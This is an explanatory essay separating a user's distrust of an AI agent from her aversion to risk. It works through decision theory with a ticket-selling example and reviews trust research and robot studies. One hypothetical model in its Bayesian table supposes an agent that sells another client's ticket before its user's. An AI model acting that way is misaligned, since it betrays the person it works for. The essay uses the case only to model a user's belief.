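# Trust in an AI agent and aversion to risk as separate reasons for refusing a risky plan

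## A refused plan and its two possible causes

AI agents are programs that plan a task, such as booking a trip or selling something online, and carry it out over several steps with little supervision. Often the person an agent works for must first accept or refuse its plan. She may refuse a risky plan because she doesn't trust the agent, meaning that she thinks it has a low probability of carrying out the plan as she wants. Or she may believe the agent but refuse the same plan because she is risk-averse, meaning that she prefers a sure, moderate result to a gamble whose average result is as good or better. Research on delegation treats these as different influences. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a paper on what people would hand over to AI agents, cites frameworks in which motivation, difficulty, risk and trust jointly determine which tasks people delegate.

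Suppose an agent has to sell a spare concert ticket for its user. The safe plan is to take a dealer's offer of 60 dollars now. The risky plan is to hold out for a private buyer who would pay 100 dollars on the evening of the concert. If that sale falls through, the user gets nothing. The agent's true chance of making the sale is 0.9, so the risky plan would bring in an average of 90 dollars per ticket.

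Ana refuses the risky plan because she gives the agent only a 0.5 chance of closing the sale. She is indifferent to risk, so she considers only the average payoff, which by her estimate is 0.5 × 100 = 50 dollars, less than 60. Ben also refuses. He correctly believes the chance is 0.9 and can work out that the average is 90 dollars, but he dislikes the one-in-ten chance of getting nothing so much that he would rather have the 60.

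### Probability, utility and expected utility

Comparing Ana and Ben on one scale requires two numbers for each of them, one for belief and one for attitude to risk. Expected utility theory has a place for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it. Utility measures how strongly the person prefers an outcome. The probability can be an objective chance or a person's degree of belief. For Ana, the chance is 0.9 but her degree of belief is 0.5, and she can only act on her belief.

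The encyclopedia's example is a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has utility 5 whatever the weather, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella therefore scores 5, and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. The decision changes because the spacing between the utilities changes, while the probability of rain stays the same. Ben differs from Ana in the spacing of his utilities.

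Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English translation of a Latin paper from 1738, described a case like Ben's. A Petersburg merchant called Caius has goods worth 10,000 rubles coming by sea. He knows that five ships in a hundred sink on this route, so his average loss is 500 rubles, but the cheapest insurance costs 800. Bernoulli assumed that an extra ruble adds less utility the more a man already owns. From this he calculated that, with the same correct odds, Caius should buy the insurance if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles and go without it if he is richer.

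Some writers would treat risk aversion as separate from utility. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) imagines two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one, and who agree that the chance of getting a table at the new place is about a half. Nate tries the new place and Kate goes to the mediocre one. The paper attributes the difference to their attitudes to risk, a third factor beside values and beliefs that standard expected utility theory leaves out. A theory that included this factor would replace the formula below, but a choice would still depend on belief and risk attitude together.

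### The acceptance threshold

Power utility describes each person's attitude to risk with one number, a. The utility of receiving an amount x is u(x) = x^a. *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family* (Wakker, 2008) reports that researchers fit this family of functions to data more often than any other. When a = 1, every extra dollar adds the same utility and the person is risk-neutral, as Ana is. When a is below 1, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, and the smaller a is, the more risk-averse the person.

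Ben's value is extreme, at a = 0.1. His utility is 60^0.1, or about 1.51, for 60 dollars and about 1.58 for 100 dollars. The first 60 dollars therefore add about 1.51 to his utility and the next 40 add only about 0.08, so he cares almost entirely about getting something rather than nothing.

The rule for accepting the risky plan follows in three steps. Write p for the chance of success that the person believes in.

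1. The safe plan has utility 60^a for certain.
2. The risky plan has expected utility p × 100^a + (1 − p) × 0^a. For any a above 0, the utility of getting nothing is 0, so only p × 100^a remains.
3. The person accepts when p × 100^a is greater than 60^a. Dividing both sides by 100^a gives p > (60/100)^a.

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold, the belief at which a person finds the two plans equally good. The last column below gives the sure sum that a person who believes the true value of 0.9 would find as good as the risky plan.

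| a | Acceptance threshold | Sure sum as good as the risky plan at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ana) | 0.60 | 90 dollars |
| 0.5 | 0.775 | 81 dollars |
| 0.1 (Ben) | 0.950 | about 35 dollars |

Ana's belief of 0.5 is below her threshold of 0.60. Ben's belief of 0.9 is much higher than hers but still below his threshold of 0.95.

Health researchers measure utility with a method called the standard gamble. They choose a best outcome, a worst outcome and one in between, then find the probability of the best outcome at which a person values a gamble between the best and worst exactly as much as getting the middle one for sure. Wakker explains that if the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, this probability equals the utility of the middle outcome. Ben's threshold of 0.95 is therefore his utility for 60 dollars on a scale where 100 dollars has a utility of 1.

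The formula does not work when a is 0 or negative. At 0 the power family becomes the logarithm, the function Bernoulli used for wealth, and at 0 and below the utility of receiving nothing is minus infinity. A person with such a value of a refuses unless success is certain. Wakker notes that subjects often behave this way when the worst outcome in a standard gamble is immediate death, but it would be odd to do so over a concert ticket.

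### What one refusal leaves open

An observer who knows the payoffs and hears one refusal learns that the person's belief p is no higher than her threshold 0.6^a, a single inequality in which both p and a are unknown.

The pairs of a and belief that lead to refusal form a region in a square, with a running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and belief from 0 to 1 up the side. The square leaves out people who enjoy gambles. The threshold is a curve that slopes down from the top left corner to 0.6 at the right edge, and everyone below it refuses. The region includes all beliefs under 0.6, where even a risk-neutral person refuses. Above 0.6 it narrows into a wedge against the left side. Someone who believes 0.775 refuses only if her a is 0.5 or less, and someone who believes 0.9 only if it is about 0.21 or less. Ana is on the right edge of the square and Ben is high up in the wedge. The region covers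 about 78 percent of the square. This isn't the probability of refusal, because we don't know that people are spread evenly over the square, but it does show that a single refusal rules out rather little.

Many of the people in the region are both distrustful and risk-averse. Suppose a third person has a belief of 0.7 and an a of 0.5. Her threshold is 0.775, so she refuses. She would accept if she believed the true value of 0.9, or if she kept her belief of 0.7 and were risk-neutral, so neither her distrust nor her risk aversion would have been enough alone. For someone with Ana's belief and Ben's a, either trait would be enough, and they would still refuse if only one were removed. In both cases, there is no good answer to which trait was the real cause.

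The same is true without power utility. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) models paid transactions with AI agents in which a user can buy protection against an agent's failure. The user buys when α × M × p̂ exceeds the premium, where M is the size of the loss, p̂ is the user's estimate of the chance of failure, and α is a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 or more. A user with α = 1 and p̂ = 0.2 therefore buys in the same cases as a user with α = 2 and p̂ = 0.1.

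An observer who has only one answer from Ben can still ask how common people like him are. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave subjects at three American universities ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery with stated odds, and classified them by how often they chose the safer one. Ben's a of 0.1 puts him in their "very risk averse" class. That class held 13 percent of choices when the top prize was 3.85 dollars, and 22 percent when all prizes were multiplied by twenty and paid in cash. The larger top prize, 77 dollars, is closer to the value of the concert ticket. At those stakes, the results imply that between 17 and 39 percent of subjects would refuse the risky plan while believing the true 0.9. The range is wide because the cut-off of 0.21 falls in the middle of Ben's class.

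Multiplying every prize by twenty changed people's choices. It would not have done so if each person had a fixed a, because the factor cancels out of the power formula. So a describes a person at a certain level of stakes, and an observer should not assume that Ben's 0.1 for a ticket also applies to a house sale. Still, people who believe the agent and refuse anyway do not seem rare enough to ignore.

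### Why the cause matters

If the agent shows Ana its true record and her belief rises to 0.9, she now accepts, because her threshold is 0.60. The third person, whose threshold is 0.775, also accepts. In general, truthful evidence can persuade anyone who underestimates the agent and whose a is above about 0.21.

It may take a lot of evidence. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI whose accuracy was set at 30 percent for grammar checks, 60 percent for travel plans and 90 percent for questions about pictures. On each trial, participants answered or let the AI answer, then saw the correct solution and gave a new estimate of the AI's accuracy. Those who believed the AI was more accurate delegated more, as Ana would. Beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they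 should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The study recorded beliefs, self-confidence and ratings of trust but not risk attitude, so it could not have identified people who declined to delegate for Ben's reason.

Suppose Ana's belief of 0.5 carries the weight of ten earlier sales, five of them successful. By Bayes' rule, three more successes in a row raise her belief to 8/13, or about 0.62, which is enough for her to accept. If she updates only half as far after each success, she needs seven in a row.

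An accurate record, however many successes it contains, will not do the same for Ben. His belief is already at 0.9, which is what accurate evidence supports, and only a record that overstated the agent's success rate could raise it above 0.95. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, call a person's trust appropriate when the probability she gives to the agent meeting her standard equals the real one. By that definition, Ana trusts the agent too little, while Ben's trust is appropriate even though he still takes the 60 dollars.

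## Trust as a belief about the agent

Ben accepts the agent's record and still won't let it try for the 100 dollars. Whether he trusts the agent depends on which of researchers' most-cited definitions of trust we use.

### Expectation, willingness and contract

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and has something to lose. They place this attitude in a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. A person's beliefs about a machine shape her attitude to it, which is trust. That attitude guides what she intends to do, and the intention becomes an action, which is reliance, if circumstances allow. An operator can therefore trust an automatic controller but leave it off because she has no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it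 saves. By this definition, Ben trusts the agent but does not rely on it.

A probability such as Ana's 0.5 is, strictly speaking, a belief. Belief comes one step before attitude in the sequence, and for Lee and See attitude also involves feeling. The two can differ, since someone can know the agent's record and still be uneasy.

Lee and See describe a rival definition as the most widely accepted one. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a party's willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, because it expects the other to do something that matters to it. They add that trust is "a willingness to take risk". Ben is unwilling to be vulnerable to the agent, so by this definition he does not trust it, although his opinion of it is correct. If he became bolder, his trust would rise without any change in that opinion. A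 measure of trust in this sense therefore cannot distinguish him from Ana.

They still include the belief in their model and call it perceived trustworthiness. It covers the trusted party's ability, benevolence (wanting to do the truster good) and integrity (keeping to principles the truster accepts). Perceived trustworthiness and a general propensity to trust others produce trust, and people then take the risk if their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. But perceived risk is also a belief, about likely gains and losses. Someone may judge all the likelihoods correctly and still dislike a gamble. The model has no separate place for that dislike, so it can only be part of the willingness.

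In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) define trust in an AI system relative to a contract, which is some behaviour, stated or implied, that the user expects from the system. The user trusts the system on that contract if she believes it can keep the contract and accepts being vulnerable to its actions. She distrusts it if she believes it cannot keep the contract and for that reason does not accept the vulnerability. If the contract is to sell the ticket for 100 dollars, Ana distrusts the agent. Ben neither trusts nor distrusts it, because he believes it can keep the contract but does not accept being vulnerable to its actions.

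Jacovi and colleagues insist that the contract be explicit. Ana may be nearly sure that the agent won't give out her phone number but doubt that it will find a buyer. She then has no single answer to the question of how much she trusts it.

Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, propose a way to keep both older definitions. Trust as an attitude, which they also call perceived trustworthiness, is a person's view of what may happen if she uses the AI. Perceived risk is her view of what may happen if she doesn't. She weighs the two to arrive at trust as an intention, which is whether or not she intends to use the AI. A driver can therefore say that she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour and still stay on her usual road.

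In the ticket case, perceived trustworthiness is a 0.9 chance of 100 dollars and a 0.1 chance of nothing. Perceived risk, despite its name, is the dealer's certain 60 dollars. Ben is right about both, so only how he weighs them against each other can explain his refusal. Wisniewski and colleagues say that risk aversion can change how a person weighs the two.

They also call a decision inappropriate when it differs from the one that the actual outcomes favour. By that standard, Ben's refusal is probably "inappropriate distrust". Zahedi and colleagues compare only the believed probability with the real one, and by that standard his trust is appropriate. The second standard is more useful for explaining why he refused, because it does not count a preference about gambles as a mistake about the agent.

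Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that many trust scales mix questions about a system's reliability with questions about whether the respondent trusts it. Their review also cites studies in which people said they trusted an AI system but did not use it, possibly because using it seemed risky, and others in which people called an AI untrustworthy but still changed their moral judgements on its advice.

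### Where the belief comes from

Zahedi and colleagues give a formal account of how a person might arrive at a number like Ana's 0.5.

1. The person has her own idea of how the task should go. From it she forms the contract, a standard that the agent's work must meet.
2. She does not know how the agent works, so she considers a set of models of it. Each model M specifies what the agent can do, the situation it starts from and the goal it pursues.
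3. She gives each model a probability, P(M).
4. For each model she judges the chance that such an agent would meet the contract, P(C | M). The paper suggests deriving this from the cost of the best plan open to that agent.
5. Her overall belief is the average of these chances, each weighted by the probability of its model: P(C) = Σ P(C | M) × P(M).

Trust, in this framework, is a quantity that rises with P(C). The table gives one set of models that would produce Ana's 0.5.

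| Ana's model of the agent | P(M) | Chance of a sale at 100 dollars | Product | P(M) after she sees one sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, and working for her | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Clumsy, and working for her | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Offers another client's ticket first | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule, which the framework assumes people use when they watch an agent at work. The products add up to 0.50, so if Ana sees the agent sell a similar ticket, the new probability of each model is its product divided by 0.50. Her belief then becomes 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.2 + 0.12 × 0.3, or about 0.72. This is above her threshold of 0.60, so she accepts. An explanation of how the agent works could also shift the probabilities.

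One success is enough here, whereas Ana needed three in a row when her 0.5 carried the weight of ten earlier sales. Two people with the same trust in an agent can therefore respond very differently to the same evidence. Even if Ana updated her trust only half as far as Bayes' rule requires after that success, as participants did in the study by Biswas and colleagues, she would reach 0.61 and accept.

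### From belief to reliance

A separate rule turns the belief into a decision. Write P for the believed chance that the agent meets the contract, U₊ for the utility if it does, U₋ for the utility if it fails, and K for the cost of turning the agent down. The person accepts when

P × U₊ + (1 − P) × U₋ > −K

Solving for P gives her acceptance threshold:

P > (−K − U₋) / (U₊ − U₋)

In the concert ticket example, utility is easiest to measure relative to the dealer's 60 dollars, with refusal set at zero. Success is then worth +40 to Ana and failure −60, and the rule gives the same thresholds as before, 0.60 for her and 0.95 for Ben.

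Reliance can change while trust stays the same. Suppose that if Ana turned the agent down, she would have to arrange the sale to the dealer herself, which she would pay 15 dollars to avoid. Her threshold falls to 0.45 and she accepts, although she still gives the agent only a 0.5 chance of succeeding.

Risk attitude can enter this rule only through the utilities. Zahedi and colleagues take the utilities as given and offer no procedure for estimating them. This matters if an agent uses the rule to work out what its user believes. An agent that used dollars in place of Ben's utilities would expect him to accept when his belief was 0.9. When he refused, it would have to conclude, wrongly, that his belief was below 0.60.

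### An experiment with robots and blocks

Zahedi and colleagues tested the part of the framework that concerns belief. They recruited 123 people online and asked them to imagine advising their company on whether to buy a robot. Each person read about the robot and its task, answered fifteen questions about trust, watched a video of the robot at work, and then answered similar questions.

Each video gave either good or bad news about the robot's performance (what it can do), its process (whether it works in the way the person would want) or its purpose (whose goal it pursues). This made six conditions, with 18 to 22 people in each. Effect sizes in the table are Cohen's d, the change in the average divided by the spread of the answers.

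| Topic | Good news | Bad news | Overall trust after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | The robot lifts a heavy block onto another | It tries, fails and stops | Fell (1.47) |
| Process | It puts the purple block within easy reach into a bowl | It first clears red blocks off a buried purple one, then puts that one in the bowl | Rose (0.65) |
| Purpose | It stacks blocks for the participant's friend in a contest | It stacks them for the friend's rival | Fell, but not significantly |

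Good news raised trust and bad news about performance lowered it, as the researchers had predicted. They had also expected bad news about process to lower trust, but trust rose.

Their explanation is that the robot got a purple block into the bowl, so participants learned that it could do the job, and this outweighed the clumsy method. The ratings in that condition fit this explanation, since performance rose by 1.21 and process by only 0.10, which was not significant. But the framework could have explained either result, depending on the contract. P(C) went up for someone who just wanted a purple block in the bowl, but down for someone who wanted the robot to do it the easiest way, as the instructions said it should. The study did not measure which contract people had in mind, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

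The weak effect of seeing the robot help a rival is also odd. It may be due partly to the small group of 18 people and partly to the questionnaire. The items deliberately focus on faith that the robot will complete its task, even in an unusual way or when the person is unsure that it can. None of them directly measures whose side participants think the robot is on. A participant who watched the robot stack blocks competently for a rival could still agree with most of them.

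At the end, participants also recommended for or against buying the robot, but all six of the study's hypotheses were about the questionnaire. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that seeing a robot succeed or fail changes people's trust ratings. It did not test the rule for reliance or measure anyone's attitude to risk.

### Doubts about competence and doubts about aims

Ana's low trust in the agent combines doubt about its skill with doubt about whom it serves. If she learns that the agent has no other client with a ticket to sell, the third model drops out and the other two now have a probability of 0.5 each. Her belief rises only to 0.55, so she still refuses. If she learns instead that the agent is not clumsy, the second model drops out and her belief rises to 0.70, which is enough for her to accept. Someone else who also starts with a belief of 0.5 might instead need to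 learn that the agent has no such client.

Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, studied whether people distinguish between these doubts. They had 400 online participants work with a simulated drone that searched for targets. In each of five rounds, the drone chose between two locations that differed in weather and number of targets. The participant could let it decide or give up 3 points to take control.

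The researchers varied both the drone's capability and its intention, which in this task meant how much risk it was willing to take. In rain, the capable drone succeeded 83 percent of the time and the less capable one never did. The bold drone tried for more targets even where failure was likely, while the cautious one preferred safer locations.

Participants noticed both differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated capability at 0.52 on average for the better drones and 0.29 for the worse ones, and risk-taking at 0.66 for the bold drones and 0.42 for the cautious ones. They also carried the two impressions over to new tasks separately. Ratings of capability changed less when the next task was mapping, which also required taking photographs in bad weather. Ratings of risk-taking changed less when the next task was firefighting, which needed a different skill but again offered a choice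 between a safer and a riskier location.

Adding the drone's perceived capability and intention to a statistical model based only on the trust rating improved predictions of whether participants would let the drone choose. In half of the sessions, the researchers told participants that another person was controlling the drone, although the same software made the choices in every session. These participants reported more trust, but they did not hand over control significantly more often.

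### When the agent has its own attitude to risk

The aim that people inferred in this experiment was an attitude to risk, so the study also shows how a person's own risk attitude can affect her trust in an agent. Xie and colleagues asked participants which location they would have chosen themselves. Those who preferred the safer location let a drone that seemed bolder decide less often, while those who preferred the riskier one let it decide more often.

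The study's coefficients allow a rough estimate of this effect. An increase in perceived risk-taking from 0.42 to 0.66, the gap between the cautious and the bold drones, lowers the odds of delegation by about a third for people who preferred the safer location and raises them by about 70 percent for people who preferred the riskier one. The preferred location is a crude measure of risk attitude, because it may also reflect what a participant believed about the drone's chances there. In the mapping task, where both locations were equally risky, the same variable represented a preference for accuracy over coverage. Still, the pattern is strong, and it fits the idea that people want an agent to take the risks they would take.

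In *Examining profiles for robotic risk assessment* (2020), Bridgwater, Giuliani and colleagues found that people trusted a risk-seeking robot significantly less than one that was risk-averse, risk-neutral or designed to treat risk as people do. They found no significant differences in trust among the other three. Forty people supervised a robot in a virtual nuclear environment, with pay that depended on performance. They could question the robot's decisions and then accept or alter them. The researchers conclude that an engineer should avoid a risk-seeking robot and can otherwise choose freely.

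The second half of that advice is stated too confidently. With only forty participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Comparing average trust in each robot can also hide the kind of match between person and robot that Xie and colleagues found. If cautious people prefer a cautious robot and bolder people prefer a neutral one, the averages may be equal even though almost everyone has a preference.

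These results also bear on how to define trust. Suppose the agent is holding out for 100 dollars and a buyer offers 90 in the afternoon. A bold agent turns the offer down. Ben would want it to take the 90, while a user who enjoys gambles might want it to wait, even though the two may agree about what the agent will do and how likely it is to get 100 dollars. Ben's risk aversion lowers the probability he gives to the agent keeping the contract if the contract is "act as I would want", but it should not affect that probability if the contract is "bring in 100 dollars by the evening". Stating the contract as an outcome therefore separates trust from risk aversion by definition.

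Trust and risk aversion may still influence each other. Wisniewski and colleagues suggest that someone with a low tolerance for risk may expect worse results both from using the AI and from doing without it. Everett and colleagues cite a systematic review of over 500 studies in 62 countries, in which people's orientation to risk was among the most consistent predictors of trust in AI. Part of that link may arise because some trust scales include willingness to rely on the AI. But if cautious people do expect worse of an agent, they will tend to have less confidence in it and also need more confidence before accepting a risky plan. More people would then refuse for both reasons than if the two traits were unrelated.

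## Risk aversion as an attitude to outcomes

Ben would give the same answer if no agent were involved. Given a choice between 60 dollars and a draw from a bag in which 90 of the 100 balls pay 100 dollars, he takes the 60. He can count the balls, and nobody's skill or loyalty affects the draw. He dislikes the spread of possible outcomes, and economists measure that dislike in money.

### Certainty equivalent and risk premium

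The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a person finds just as good as the gamble. The risk premium is the gamble's average payoff minus the certainty equivalent, which is how much she would give up, on average, to avoid the uncertainty. Ben's utility for x dollars is x^0.1, which gives the following values for the bag.

1. The average payoff is 0.9 × 100 = 90 dollars.
2. The expected utility is 0.9 × 100^0.1, or about 1.426.
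3. The certainty equivalent is the amount c for which c^0.1 = 1.426. Raising both sides to the tenth power gives about 35 dollars.
4. The risk premium is 90 − 35 = 55 dollars.

A positive premium means the person is risk-averse about this gamble, a premium of zero means she is neutral, and a negative premium means she enjoys the risk.

The average in step 1 has to come from the person's own belief. Ana thinks the agent has a 0.5 chance of selling her ticket, so the average payoff of its plan is 50 dollars by her own belief. Her certainty equivalent is also 50 dollars, so her premium is zero. An observer who subtracted her certainty equivalent from the true average of 90 dollars would find a premium of 40 dollars and wrongly call her risk-averse. This is why the definition of risk aversion specifies known odds.

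Experimenters often find a certainty equivalent with a list of choices. In *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, Holzmeister and Stefan (2020) gave students in Innsbruck nine choices between a gamble and a sure sum. The gamble offered an even chance of 15 or 5 euros, and the sure sum rose from 5 to 15 euros in steps of 1.25. Someone who first takes the sure sum at 8.75 euros has a certainty equivalent between 7.50 and 8.75 euros. Since the gamble averages 10 euros, her risk premium is between 1.25 and 2.50 euros.

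### What curved utility says about a person

Expected utility theory attributes all risk aversion about money to a utility curve that flattens as it rises, like Ben's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example of why this may be too simple. Two people prefer one cup of coffee to a coin flip between two cups and none. One can't tolerate more than one cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first, but won't give up a guaranteed cup without the prospect of something much better. Expected utility theory has to give both people the same flattening curve, although only the first person gets less from a second cup.

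Ben's curve is hard to believe as a description of how he values money. If he had a = 0.1 for every sum, he would keep his 60 dollars rather than accept a coin flip between nothing and 61,000 dollars, since the prize would have to exceed 60 × 2^10 = 61,440 dollars for him to accept. The curve also explains his refusal only if he considers the ticket money in isolation. If Ben has 10,000 dollars in savings and we apply a = 0.1 to his total wealth, as Bernoulli would have done, his acceptance threshold falls from 0.95 to about 0.601, and he accepts the agent's plan.

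The economist Matthew Rabin proved a general result of this kind in 2000. According to the encyclopedia, an expected utility maximizer who would refuse an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or gaining any sum, however large. Real people refuse the first bet but would accept the second for a large enough gain. So the value of a is a convenient summary of what Ben does with one ticket, but probably not the reason he does it.

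Some common choices don't fit any utility curve. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953. Most people prefer a 0.10 chance of 5 million dollars to a 0.11 chance of 1 million. Most also prefer 1 million for certain to a gamble with a 0.89 chance of 1 million, a 0.10 chance of 5 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires 0.10 × u(5m) > 0.11 × u(1m). The second requires u(1m) > 0.89 × u(1m) + 0.10 × u(5m), which simplifies to the opposite, 0.11 × u(1m) > 0.10 × u(5m). An extra 0.01 chance of nothing matters more to people when the alternative is certain, as a safe plan nearly is.

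### Loss aversion and weighted probabilities

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, replaced both parts of expected utility. In their theory, cumulative prospect theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point rather than total wealth, and they multiply these values by decision weights instead of probabilities. A common version uses these formulas:

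v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(−x) = −λ × x^β for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The exponents α and β make each additional unit of gain or loss count for less than the one before. A λ above 1 makes a loss count for more than an equal gain, which is loss aversion. A γ below 1 gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The weighting function for losses has the same shape but its own exponent. A plan with one gain and one loss has the value w(p) × v(gain) + w(1 − p) × v(loss).

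Suppose the dealer raises his offer to 85 dollars. The agent's plan still averages 90, so a risk-neutral person who believes the agent's 0.9 chance of success would accept it. A second person believes the same probability and differs only in counting losses double (λ = 2). If she already thinks of the dealer's 85 dollars as hers, success is a gain of 15 and failure a loss of 85. The plan is then worth 0.9 × 15 − 2 × 0.1 × 85 = −3.5 to her, so she refuses.

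Her answer depends on the reference point. If she counts from nothing, every outcome is a gain, λ has no effect and she accepts. A seller who paid 150 dollars for the ticket and counts from that price sees only losses. Suppose his β is 0.5, he weights probabilities correctly and the dealer is again offering 60. He will lose 90 dollars for certain with the dealer and either 50 or 150 with the agent, so his threshold is about 0.53. This is below a risk-neutral person's threshold of 0.60, so he takes gambles that Ana would refuse even if she agreed with him about the odds. Tversky and Kahneman describe this as a regular pattern in which people avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a loss is likely.

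A refusal caused by probability weighting looks much more like distrust. Take a person with γ = 0.75 who has no loss aversion and values each dollar equally. She believes the agent's chance of success is 0.9, and will say so if asked, but the formula gives w(0.9) = 0.81, so the plan is worth 81 dollars to her and she takes the dealer's 85. A risk-neutral person who believed the chance was only 0.81 would make the same choice about this plan at every price. An observer who sees only her choices about this plan could easily conclude that she doubts the agent. But more evidence of the agent's success rate would not change her mind, just as it would not change Ben's. She would also undervalue a draw from the bag with 90 winning balls, which involves no agent.

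Raising the chance of success from 0.9 to 1 is worth about 19 dollars to her, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 is worth less than 8. If the agent could guarantee the sale, she would no longer be reluctant at all.

Choices like hers may also come from mistakes rather than an attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues caution that it can be hard to tell whether people treat low, middling and high probabilities differently because they weight risks or because they make simple errors in reasoning about probability.

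### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory in which a person can have sound beliefs, value every dollar equally and still reasonably refuse a gamble that is better on average. Besides utility and probability, the person has a risk function r, which determines how much the better outcomes count. For a plan with two outcomes, the formula is

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))

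where p is the chance of the better outcome. She starts from what she is sure to get at a minimum and adds the possible improvement, scaled by r(p). If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p² and utility equals money, the agent's plan is worth 0 + 0.81 × 100 = 81 dollars, and she takes the dealer's 85.

Buchak's theory uses almost the same arithmetic as probability weighting. But Tversky and Kahneman set out to describe what people do, including their mistakes, while Buchak's r represents a considered view of how much a possible improvement is worth when it puts a guaranteed minimum at risk. Her theory also permits the choices that Allais described, for instance with r(p) = p² and utility equal to the square root of money.

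Some philosophers keep expected utility and describe the outcomes more fully. On their view, getting nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than just getting nothing, because it comes with regret. Ben's possible outcomes would then be 100 dollars, or nothing plus regret over the 60 he could have had. This fuller description makes his refusal consistent with expected utility theory, but an agent that recorded only dollars would still miss his reason for refusing.

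The next table compares a risk-neutral person with four others, one for each explanation. All five know the odds. Each entry is a certainty equivalent in dollars, and the loss-averse person measures gains and losses relative to the sure sum on offer.

| Person | 0.9 chance of 100, otherwise 0 | 0.9 chance of 100, otherwise 50 | 0.1 chance of 100, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 90 | 95 | 10 |
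| Curved utility, a = 0.5 | 81 | 94.2 | 1 |
| Loss aversion, λ = 2 | 81.8 | 90.9 | 5.3 |
| Probability weighting, γ = 0.75 | 81.2 | 90.6 | 15.6 |
| Risk-weighted utility, r(p) = p² | 81 | 90.5 | 1 |

The four people who are not risk-neutral place almost the same value on the agent's plan, and all of them refuse it when the dealer offers 85 dollars. But if the venue buys back unsold tickets for 50 dollars, the risk premium of the person with curved utility falls from 9 dollars to less than 1, while the premiums of the other three fall only by half. If a plan instead has a small chance of a large payoff, the person who weights probabilities would pay more than the average payoff for it, so she could be mistaken for someone who trusts the agent too much.

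### Robots with a model of cautious people

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to use these ideas in machines. It gave robots a prospect-theory model of the people around them and compared it with the "noisily rational" model common in robotics. In the noisily rational model, a person chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(θ × average reward). She almost always chooses the action with the higher average reward when θ is large, and chooses at random when θ = 0. With two options, this model can never predict that most people will choose the one with the lower average. The paper's "risk-aware" model can, because it replaces the average reward with the prospect-theory value.

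In the first test, 30 people recruited online imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would bring a 500-dollar ticket, while stopping would make them late and lead to a different fine. On average, stopping was better when the light turned red 95 percent of the time, and accelerating was better when it turned red 5 percent of the time. Most people stopped in both cases.

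The researchers scored each model by the logarithm of the gap between predicted and actual choices, so a lower number is better. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7 and the noisily rational one −3.3. The risk-aware model's advantage came entirely from the 5 percent condition, where people's caution cost them money on average. At 95 percent the two models did equally well.

The second task was to stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80 percent of the time, so it averaged 21. Most of the 50 people who answered online chose the stable tower. The risk-aware model scored −8.7 and the other model scored −1.3.

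Ten people then built towers with the real arm, and they chose the stable tower in 75 percent of trials. The noisily rational model predicted that they would build the unstable tower, so the arm often reached for a cup they wanted. With the risk-aware model, the person and the arm finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Kwon and colleagues report both differences as significant, though the result for distance (t = 2.24 with ten people) narrowly misses the usual 5 percent level in a two-sided test.

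The prediction scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers fitted both models to the same choices on which they scored them, and the risk-aware model has six adjustable numbers while the other has one. The paper's appendix reports a better test, in which 17 people played two maze games. The researchers fitted the models to each player's moves in one maze and predicted the same player's moves in the other, and the risk-aware model still did better.

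The mazes also produced a pattern that a single value of *a* could not explain. Twelve of the 17 players chose a 5 percent chance of 25 points over a certain 2. Fifteen gave up a higher average to avoid a 5 percent chance of losing 10. So at least ten players sought risk in the first case and avoided it in the second.

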